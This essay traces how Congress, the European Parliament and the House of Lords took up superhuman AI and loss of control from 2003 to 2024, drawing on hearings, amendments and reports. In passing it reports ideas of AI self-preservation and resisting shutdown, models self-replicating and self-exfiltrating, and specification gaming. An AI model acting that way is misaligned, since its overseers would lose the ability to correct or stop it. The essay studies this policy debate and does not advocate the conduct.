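By June 2026, Sherman was more specific. In an amendment he submitted to another bill, he proposed that the government work with AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", or otherwise set their own goals (Sherman 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Self-replication and ambition were already part of the discussion in 2003. Self-preservation was new and is the item most directly connected with loss of control, since a system that tries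 to preserve itself has a reason to resist being shut down.

### Congress's concern or one member's

This clause could be read as proof that Congress had recognised the danger of smarter-than-human AI by 2003, since a clause in an enacted law is the strongest evidence of official thinking a legislature can produce. Both chambers approved the wording, and AI appears in the Act twice, once among the concerns for the programme and once among the topics for review. The enacted phrase is also more precise than Sherman's "nonhuman intelligence", which suggests that at least one other person thought about it.

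The events leading up to it suggest the opposite. Boehlert's bill did not mention intelligence until Sherman amended it. At the hearing, most members asked about medicine, foreign competition, public opinion and genetically modified food, which several saw as a warning of what happens when an industry loses the public's trust. The committee accepted Sherman's wording, which required no spending, and rejected his request for money the same day. The bill's leaders then presented it to the House without mentioning intelligence, and 405 members voted for a research programme worth more than two billion dollars.

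The second reading is therefore much more convincing. Without Sherman, the clause would probably not exist, and the votes for the bill are almost no evidence of what other members thought of superhuman machines. They do show that the idea had become uncontroversial enough to include in a statute, three years after Sherman's staff worried that mentioning it would make him look strange.

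## Superintelligence before legislative committees, 2016 to 2018

Brad Sherman was almost alone in Congress when he warned in 2000 and 2003 about machines more intelligent than people. Between 2016 and 2018, when famous scientists and businessmen were discussing the possibility in the newspapers, legislators in Washington, Strasbourg and London considered it too. American senators asked witnesses about it, then turned to other subjects. The European Parliament adopted a sentence about AI surpassing human intellect, but only after a committee had removed the warning from it. A House of Lords committee decided that bias, data and jobs mattered more.

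### What had changed outside

In 2012 a team of academics won ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. They used a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting many layers of simple connected units. Greg Brockman told senators that this win had started the boom in AI (*Statement of Greg Brockman*). Companies soon used the same methods to recognise speech, translate conversations and help drivers. In March 2016 a program built by Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

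In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve its own design might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far greater ability. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. Its makers would therefore have to get the goal right before the system became too powerful to correct. Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that operators might be too slow to stop a machine with the wrong goal, and Bostrom explained why the machine might also resist them.

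Most people heard a much shorter version. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla, compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Of the two, legislators mentioned only Musk by name in the proceedings described below.

### The Senate hearing of November 2016

The Senate Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2016. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, said at the hearing that it was the first in Congress on AI. His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully described it as the first "focused solely" on the subject, which allows for the nanotechnology hearing of 2003.

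Cruz's opening statement was about economic growth and foreign rivals. He compared AI to the assembly line, the aeroplane and the internet, and cited a forecast that it could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He warned that giving up leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could affect national security as well as trade. British ministers had spoken about Japan in much the same way in 1983. Cruz mentioned privacy, changes in the workplace and unspecified "potential threats", but not machines that might exceed human intelligence or escape control.

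The committee had announced five witnesses. Four appeared, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), an account by an association of computing researchers:

- Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company
- Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University
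- Steve Chien, who worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA.

Cruz raised the distant danger half-jokingly during questions. "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he asked, referring to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films (Route Fifty, 2016). He also asked whether Musk was right about the demon. Horvitz replied that Hollywood had encouraged a lot of exaggeration and that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search only the space people set out for them. Brockman thought general AI, a system able to do many different tasks, might be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016).

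The witnesses agreed that no threat was imminent but that people should start thinking about the problem at once. Horvitz said it was useful to imagine what could go wrong in order to prevent it. He thought it was worth answering some questions early, including how to stop systems from updating themselves or changing their own programming. This was a serious point about loss of control, but no account of the hearing describes a senator following it up.

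Members were more interested in other matters. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how the country could win the "talent war" for AI specialists. The Florida Democrat Bill Nelson also quoted Musk, but about jobs. Musk had predicted that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living, and Nelson asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" (Inverse). Musk's name therefore came up at the same hearing in support of concerns about both job displacement and something like loss of control. The witnesses treated legal liability for a computer's mistakes as more pressing than general AI, and the recommendation CRA heard most often was more federal money for basic research. CRA's own members would have benefited from that money, but The Register also reported that all the witnesses wanted it.

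### The witnesses' written statements

The written evidence covered safety in more detail. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, told the subcommittee that researchers were trying to make systems behave "in accordance with human preferences". He mentioned fears that smart systems might alter "their own operating parameters and machinery", but didn't say who held them, and he treated them as a subject for research. He wrote that as systems gained autonomy, the values guiding their decisions should be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society".

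Misalignment therefore appeared in a Senate document by 2016, under something close to its modern name. But Horvitz gave a modest example, a self-driving car that had to weigh the risk of injuring its passengers against the risk to pedestrians. The problem there is choosing the right values and writing them down, and the car does not resist human control. Horvitz also spent much more of his statement on hospitals, road accidents and training for workers.

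Horvitz was unlikely to defend Musk's warning. He had told the BBC the year before that he did not believe people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, as Gizmodo pointed out before the hearing. Brockman was a likelier advocate, because Musk was then one of OpenAI's two chairmen. Yet Brockman's statement does not mention superintelligence or machines escaping control. He wrote that the field was moving from narrow systems, which do one thing extremely well, to general ones that could "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble". He wanted the government to measure this progress through public contests and by gathering its own information, so that officials could tell real advances from hype.

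He argued for early work on AI safety by comparing it to internet security. Engineers had built the internet first and added security afterwards, and hackers were still breaking into companies as a result. He thought AI developers should consider safety, security and ethics "as early as possible". This argument was probably easier to put to a committee concerned with competitiveness because it did not depend on alarming predictions about AI.

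The House held a hearing devoted to general AI on 26 June 2018. According to the hearing charter (US House of Representatives, 2018), members wanted to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence and to explore the "game-changing potential" of general intelligence. Brockman appeared again, and his written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sherman had asked in 2003 when a machine would exceed the most intelligent human, whereas Brockman's definition was about work, which made general AI sound more like an economic event than the arrival of a new species.

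### How the European Parliament's warning shrank

The European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected assembly, cannot normally introduce legislation, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose some. In 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee began preparing such a request on robots, which meant that members had to agree on a text rather than only ask questions. The rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting it, was Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg.

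*Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) was mostly about who should pay when a robot that has learned from experience causes harm. The draft of 31 May 2016 also contained a recital, one of the numbered statements of reasons at the start of a resolution, about AI surpassing human intellect. The recital changed a great deal over the next eight months.

| Date | Text | Wording on AI surpassing human intellect |
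|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Delvaux's draft | It could happen "within the space of a few decades" and, without preparation, challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and perhaps to survive |
| 26 October 2016 | An amendment listed under Delvaux's name | It could happen "in a long-term perspective"; the reference to control remains |
| 26 October 2016 | Another amendment | Without close monitoring, it could challenge human control "at some future point" |
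| 27 January 2017 | The committee's report | It could happen "in the long-term"; no reference to control or survival |
| 16 February 2017 | The adopted resolution | The same as the committee's report |

The first version describes loss of control unusually plainly for a legislative document, referring to "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and "the survival of the species". International Business Times linked the committee's work to Bostrom's book and concluded that European lawmakers seemed to be listening to him. The recital resembles his argument but names no source, and Hawking's and Musk's warnings could just as easily have inspired it.

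Committee members might have thought the recital alarmist, or out of place in a document about liability. Parltrack, an independent database of the Parliament's documents, lists the two amendments in *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* and elsewhere. They would have described the danger as more distant without denying it, but the committee went further and removed all mention of it. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) keeps only the possibility that AI could surpass people, without explaining why anyone should worry about it. Delvaux was still interested in the subject, and that January she told the news site EurActiv that without rules, robots might turn on their human masters.

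Other changes went in the opposite direction. The committee added a general principle that it was essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Delvaux's draft had also asked for quick checks on the technology's "real risks and opportunities". The committee rewrote that paragraph to ask the Commission and national governments to encourage research into possible long-term risks. Both changes remained in the text that the European Parliament adopted, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

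The sentence on control does not seem to be the missing warning in another form, because the rest of its paragraph is about robots complementing people's abilities rather than replacing them, and about children and elderly people becoming emotionally attached to machines. Members could support control at all times without believing that a machine would ever try to take it. The committee's report also called for designers to build in a "kill switch", according to International Business Times. Such a switch is a good precaution against malfunction, but it would help against Bostrom's superintelligence only if the machine could not prevent people from using it.

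### Asimov's laws and the vote in Strasbourg

The resolution also cites the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science-fiction stories in the 1940s. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being, must obey human orders unless they would cause such an injury, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two rules. The recital makes the sensible point that the laws must be treated as directed at designers, producers and operators, because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code".

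This comes close to stating one half of the alignment problem, that nobody knew how to write "do not harm people" as an instruction a machine would reliably follow. Members drew a legal conclusion from it and placed the duties on people. Delvaux's draft had done so only until robots "become or are made self-aware", if they ever did. The adopted text drops that condition and applies the laws to the makers of all robots, including those with "built-in autonomy and self-learning", which made the rule clearer and less speculative.

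Members debated the report on 15 February 2017 and voted the next day. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's procedure database, gives the result as 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The final text omits a recital from the committee's report about robots destroying more jobs than they created, which had suggested examining a tax on their work. The recital on AI surpassing human intellect went through unchanged. By then, unlike a robot tax, it would not have required anyone to do or pay anything.

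The resolution shows that a majority accepted superhuman AI as a long-term possibility and wanted research into long-term risks, but not that they expected to lose control. The Commission responded mostly by discussing investment. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, called the report crucial and pointed to SPARC, an existing partnership with industry that also examined ethical and legal questions (The Parliament Magazine).

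### The case for present harms in London

British committees took up the subject at about the same time. In October 2016 the Commons science committee published a report on robotics and AI. The committee thought it was too early for rules covering the whole field, but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin immediately. It proposed a standing commission on AI to do this, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

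The House of Lords then set up a select committee on AI under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. In nine months it received about 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions of oral evidence. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out in April 2018 with 74 recommendations. The Lords debated it on 19 November, in the debate where Viscount Hanworth complained about Lighthill.

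Clement-Jones told the House that the committee had worked while media coverage swung between "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" and uncritical enthusiasm. He said its members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk" (Hansard (2018)). The evidence had persuaded the committee that people could avoid the risks of AI or reduce their effects. He added that the members had largely agreed with one another.

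The Bishop of Oxford, a member of the committee, explained the choice most fully. Conscious machines, killer robots and AGI had kept him awake when he first took an interest in AI. He now thought they were probably more than a generation away, and that the risks already present were more troubling. His picture of AI had changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collected information about its owner. Political campaigns were already using AI to aim advertisements at voters, and he expected immense disruption within ten years in the Dearne Valley in Yorkshire, where warehouses and call centres had replaced the coal mines.

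Lord Hollick said that call centres employed a little under a million people, and that an industry expert had told the committee AI would replace 40 per cent of those jobs by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. He also described a deal that gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records from a London hospital. The Information Commissioner had found that the deal breached data protection law. Lord Holmes of Richmond feared that AI would fail without public support, as genetically modified food had. Members of Congress had made the same comparison about nanotechnology in 2003.

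These harms were easier for a committee to address, because people could complain about them and institutions could respond. A regulator could investigate the hospital, the government could pay for retraining, and companies could audit their data for prejudice. The committee did not think AI needed a new regulator. None of these peers suggested a comparable measure against superintelligence. There was also a fear that alarming stories would damage public trust, and so delay the benefits of a technology whose ordinary uses people were only beginning to understand.

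The committee's proposed code for AI does refer to serious physical danger. According to the Bishop, its final principle was that machines should not receive "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle is about people delegating such power to machines rather than losing control of them.

### The replies

Nobody in these proceedings argued that superintelligence should come before bias or jobs. Those who replied discussed whether it could wait, as Brockman did in his comparison with internet security. Delvaux had made a similar point in the draft recital, where the danger depended on people failing to prepare. Nobody knew how much time there was, and the Bishop's "more than a generation" and Brockman's "ten to a hundred years" are very different bases for policy. Brockman's range began in 2026, within the careers of many of his listeners.

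Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal, had helped to found a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, but most of his speech was about nearer risks. He was uneasy about prison sentences or surgery being decided by an algorithm whose errors nobody could trace, and about companies holding records of everyone's movements. He wanted governments to use the wealth from automation to employ far more carers and pay them better. In the speech, reprinted by Parallel Parliament, he supports the committee's priorities almost throughout.

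Near the end, Rees discussed machines that might become equal to people. He said they would first have to learn about human behaviour by watching real homes and workplaces, which would be painfully slow for a computer that normally practised on millions of games. He thought they might never overcome this. If they did, their much faster thoughts and reactions "could then give them advantages over us". He noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero program had reached its goal several years before its creators expected, but that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees concluded only that people should be aware of AI's potential. Since he thought it rash to predict even the next 20 years, he had less reason than the Bishop to assume that the risks were far off.

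Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour defence secretary, gave a better reason not to separate the two kinds of risk. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, Reid (2018) told peers about "specification gaming", in which a system solves its assigned problem in a way its designers never intended. He compared it to people finding ways to cheat. A self-driving car, for example, might develop bad habits because of the goals its makers had given it. He said that putting an idea such as "the public good" into a machine's goals was "a far harder and more complex challenge than machine intelligence".

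Reid, a member of the legislature rather than a witness, was describing misalignment, and he explained it in more detail than Horvitz did in his statement to the Senate. His explanation also answers part of the case for concentrating on the present, because learning systems already had the fault he described. The fault would matter more in a more capable machine, and Reid said that a machine might learn to act in biased, unethical or even criminal ways "no matter how intelligent" it was.

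But Reid was worried that when something went wrong, the programmer, the supplier and the owner would all blame one another. He proposed that every system should have a responsible human "parent", with an auditable record of who had written, tested and deployed its software. Such a record would help investigators find out who had given a car the wrong goals, and the owner could then take the car off the road. Reid did not go on to discuss loss of control. He assumed, as the European Parliament had with its kill switch, that the machine would not prevent people from stopping it.

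## The US Senate's oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free program that answers questions in fluent prose. The company's co-founder Greg Brockman had testified to Congress in 2016 and 2018. Teachers worried first, because pupils could use ChatGPT to cheat on homework. By the following May, Fortune (2023) reported, people also feared that such programs would mislead the public, violate copyright and upend some jobs, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been to the White House.

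On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, at the first of six "Oversight of A.I." hearings it held up to September 2024. Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, said that senators could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". His remark, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is unusually direct evidence of what prompted a legislature to take up a subject, in this case a product launch rather than an accident or a scientist's warning. Hearings also became more frequent. By 25 July the Judiciary Committee had held five on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

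Several senators had tried ChatGPT themselves. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place, and the tweet gave an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. These experiments probably helped make fake content a main topic of the hearing. A user can quickly check whether a chatbot invents an address but has no comparable way to check whether a future system would obey its operators.

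The other strong influence was regret about social media. A law known as Section 230 had shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever having come to "plead with us to regulate them".

### How a threat to humanity became a question about jobs

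In his opening statement, Blumenthal said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. When questioning Altman, he mentioned jobs again, then read out Altman's earlier statement that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added. He said this was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

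The words Blumenthal had just read out can hardly refer to unemployment, which can ruin whole towns but does not threaten the existence of humanity. He had replaced a danger that Congress had barely discussed with job displacement, on which it had held hearings since 1955. He also had remedies for displacement, as he had already spoken of retraining workers and helping them to move.

Asked about jobs, Altman said he expected a significant effect that nobody could predict in detail, and "far greater jobs on the other side". He said people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, then talked about training programmes.

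Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", Marcus said, and it was "germane to find out".

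When Blumenthal let him reply, Altman repeated that jobs mattered, then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not mention extinction or superhuman intelligence. Blumenthal thanked him and called on Hawley. A senator had put the threat to humanity on the record, but nobody had explained how it might come about.

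Blumenthal had talked to Altman in private, and near the end of the hearing he said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate", so his focus on jobs does not necessarily mean that he had misunderstood. He may have thought that jobs were what his colleagues and constituents could grasp, or he may have been returning to his own main worry. Altman ran a company that was selling the technology, and had reasons to be reassuring. Marcus said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to somebody sitting next to him, which a reader cannot judge from the transcript.

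### Escaping models and "whose values"

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, spoke much more bluntly about the possibility of mass death. He asked the witnesses to assume that the AI community had a "berserk wing" that "intentionally or unintentionally" could use AI to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman called for independent audits, safety tests, and a new agency to license the most capable models. Kennedy had asked about dangerous people using AI, but Altman's example of a safety test concerned what a model might do itself. It would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

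Operators might be unable to switch off a model that could escape, so Altman was proposing a test for one way they could lose control. Nobody asked why a model might try to escape. Kennedy asked Altman to send the information, then asked whether he would be qualified to run the agency and how much money he made.

"Alignment" also came up in a sense that has little to do with AI escaping control. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked about the power of a few large companies, Altman said it was important "whose values" the systems were aligned to, and that society as a whole should decide. His answer concerned who chooses the systems' aims, and a search of the transcript for "align" finds it much more easily than any discussion of misalignment.

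Altman said near the end of the hearing that it had dealt mostly with current risks. He thought this appropriate, but wanted senators to spend time on more capable systems too. A few minutes later Hawley read out the harms he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked whether he had missed anything and carried on without waiting for an answer.

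### Three explanations in July

The second hearing, on 25 July 2023, was very different, mainly because of the witnesses. Two were academic computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The third was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, a rival to ChatGPT. Their testimony is in a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

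Stuart Russell told the Senate in 2023 that researchers had for decades built systems whose workings they understood, but now trained circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters whose inner workings were a mystery. He said his own research was on the problem of control: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more ..." In the written version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces, he wrote of entities that "will eventually become" more powerful, so he meant future systems rather than the chatbots of 2023.

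Russell called the core difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system pursues a fixed objective that its makers have specified badly. He gave an example the senators already knew: social media companies had trained programs to maximise clicks, and the programs learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. Language models were worse in one respect, because nobody knew what their objectives were. They learned to imitate people, and had probably absorbed some human goals in the process.

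This is Norbert Wiener's 1960 argument about the purpose put into a machine, with social media in place of the enchanted broom. The example suited this audience because senators who regretted their failure to regulate social media could see misalignment as something that had already happened, and not only as a prediction about machines that did not exist.

Bengio was more concerned with timing. He said that he and many other leading researchers had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought it might take a few years or decades. He said severe harm could come from malicious people, or without anyone intending it, "if an AI system develops strategies that are misaligned with our values and norms". He asked governments to watch four things: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems are aligned, how much raw intellectual power they have, and what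 they can affect in the world. This scheme separates misalignment from loss of control, since a badly aligned system with little power and no internet access can do only limited damage.

Eric Horvitz used a self-driving car as his example when he raised the subject with the Senate in 2016. Bengio later testified that misalignment could cause a catastrophe.

Amodei divided the risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The long-term risks included the question of whether models might threaten humanity "as they become truly autonomous". He focused on the medium term, specifically on people using AI to make biological weapons. He thought that in two to three years AI might supply the specialised knowledge that most would-be attackers lacked. This kind of misuse depends on the system following its user's instructions.

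He came closer to discussing misalignment when he explained how Anthropic trained Claude. The company wrote down a set of principles and trained the model in a loop that checked whether its answers agreed with them. "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles," he said. He also told senators that companies could not easily detect all of a system's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, and that this release created the risk. Both are important admissions from a developer, but he made the first in answer to a question about elections.

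### Which senators took it up

Before any of the witnesses had spoken, Senator Blumenthal raised the fear that AI could get out of control. He had read their written testimony, and at home in Connecticut the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary". He said that people were gripped by the image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and that the testimony reinforced such fears. He wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures. The dangers he listed included an AI "programmed to resist any turning off" and one that responded with nuclear weapons to an attack that was not happening.

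The first of these is loss of control in the strict sense. Ten weeks earlier, the same senator had understood a threat to humanity to mean a threat to jobs. He still worried about jobs, but he now mentioned extinction too, describing the dangers as "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

In his second round of questions, he returned to the subject and said superhuman AI suggested to him a system that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply. He did not explain why a system would do any of this. He spoke of malign people, mistakes by AI and "malign operation of AI itself", but did not use Russell's idea that a badly specified goal would be enough to cause such harm.

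He also made the witnesses sound more certain than they were. He said they all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away but perhaps only a couple of years. Bengio politely corrected him, saying it could be a few years but could also be "a couple of decades". Amodei thought truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much.

When Blumenthal asked whether people could develop countermeasures, all three witnesses thought they were worth attempting. Bengio calculated that good regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of about 100, though not to zero. He wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defences, in case one of those countries stopped being a democracy. Russell proposed that the government order companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build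 biological weapons. A company that could not prove its system would never break the rules again might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to learn how its systems worked.

Other senators had different priorities. Hawley said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, asked what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan, and read from a newspaper report about workers in Kenya who had been paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent material for ChatGPT. When he said "control", as he often did, he meant what his predecessors had meant when they talked about monopolies. Klobuchar asked about faked election videos and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' royalties.

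The clearest statement about loss of control came from the subcommittee's chair, which gives it some weight, but it was one member's view and the subcommittee did not adopt it as a finding. The bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a few weeks earlier did not address loss of control. It would have ensured that AI companies could not use Section 230 to avoid lawsuits.

### The House hearing and the closed forums

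The House Science Committee had taken up AI on 22 June, between the two Senate hearings. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rough version of the proceedings. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, said that ChatGPT had taken the world by storm and that perhaps the most important question for Congress was how to support innovation in AI so that it served the national interest. He cited a ranking of universities by the number of AI papers they published, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, mentioned existential risk in one sentence of her opening statement, saying that "some have even posited" it.

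Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, made one of that year's most technical proposals on alignment at this hearing. He asked for ambitious research into designing agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations". He also wanted companies to report any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a measure of the calculation needed to build a model. He justified these proposals in the committee's own terms, saying that a serious accident could make the United States lose its lead in AI, just as accidents had set back nuclear power. Someone who read only the chairman's statement would think the hearing was another debate about a race with a rival country, and would miss that a witness used the race to argue for safety.

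The Senate also discussed these risks in private. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, including one on risk and alignment. The forums were closed to the public and have no published transcripts. The surviving records are mainly the participants' written statements and a policy "roadmap" that the four senators issued in May 2024. The statements are evidence of what senators heard, and the roadmap is evidence of what four of them were willing to endorse, but neither records what anyone asked or how the others responded. The searchable record lacks the session most likely to have dealt with misalignment at length, so a small number of public remarks on the subject in 2023 does not prove that senators were uninterested.

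### Former insiders in September 2024

The last hearing in the series, on 17 September 2024, was called "Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who taught at Berkeley and advised a Californian group on technology and democracy.

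Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told senators that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI. He quoted the OpenAI definition of AGI that Brockman had given to the House in 2018, but he used it to explain why he had left the company, whereas Brockman had used it to explain the company's ambition. He told the subcommittee that he had "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI", TechTarget reported, and that he and other former employees doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. He thought the whole industry had reasons to release products too quickly. He asked for tests before and after release, a requirement to share the results, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

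Part of his testimony was about ordinary management. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). This is indirectly relevant to loss of control, because a company that neglects its security is less likely to notice a system or a thief bypassing it.

The industry's requests for regulation had greatly impressed Durbin in May 2023. Harris said companies made these requests in public while their lobbyists came in "with the goal of killing or hobbling" every bill on AI. The article *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* also reports his argument that a single federal law would help the companies, which might otherwise have to comply with 50 different state laws.

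The choice of witnesses suggests how the subcommittee's questions had changed. In May 2023 Hawley told Altman that he was trying to understand what language models could do. Sixteen months later senators called people who had left AI companies and asked whether those companies should be trusted to govern themselves. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, describes the hearing's purpose as finding out how and why the government should regulate the industry. The witnesses insisted that it was not too late to do so.

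### Did industry set the terms?

Some of the strongest criticism of the series concerns assumptions that all sides shared. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. The approach draws heavily on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had testified beside Ray Kurzweil in 2003. Winner had argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it.

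Leach found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies that build it are serving American values. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. Altman had said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not, while senators tended to talk as though the benefit were assured. In Leach's view, this way of talking made present harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage, seem worth accepting for the benefits, and made strict rules seem futile or un-American.

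The paper says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and elsewhere puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But its appendix lists 21 witnesses, split more evenly between industry and other groups.

| Subject of the hearing | Witnesses | Industry only | Partly or formerly industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Principles for regulation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
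| Legislation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Journalism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Election deepfakes | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 5 |

Eight of 21 is 38 per cent. Adding witnesses with past or partial ties raises the figure to 62 per cent, about the same as ten of sixteen, but those added include Saunders, who warned senators about his former employer, and Marcus, who told them that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us".

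Some of the evidence for influence is also weaker than it looks. To show that senators absorbed the idea of inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Booker using the same image. But Booker said it in May 2023 and Dally in September, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally. The paper also presents Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of nationalism, next to an executive's argument for a light touch. In the transcript, she was asking Congress to put in guardrails and not leave the job to other countries.

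The academic witnesses proposed going well beyond the "precision regulation" of particular uses that IBM recommended. Marcus wanted a safety review, like the FDA's review of medicines, before any company released a system to 100 million people, and a regulator able to recall products afterwards. Bengio asked governments to stop companies from publishing more of their large trained models, because anyone could cheaply adapt them for harmful purposes. Russell wanted a kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers. When Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no. Senators listened, and by July Blumenthal was listing licences, independent audits and legal limits on some uses as areas of growing agreement between the parties.

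Strict proposals could still reflect the industry's influence, because Altman had asked for licences as well. Marcus warned that large companies could use burdensome rules to keep out small competitors, while "nothing really happens" to make the technology safer.

Leach is most convincing about the idea of a pause. That March, Marcus had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Leach notes that Bengio and Russell had signed it too. When Hawley asked about the letter, Altman said it had the wrong frame and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said the world would not wait. Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus replied, "I would agree," explaining that he had signed to draw attention to the problems. A critic of the companies had accepted that nobody would stop them, and the senators went on to discuss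 rules for systems they had assumed would continue to be developed.

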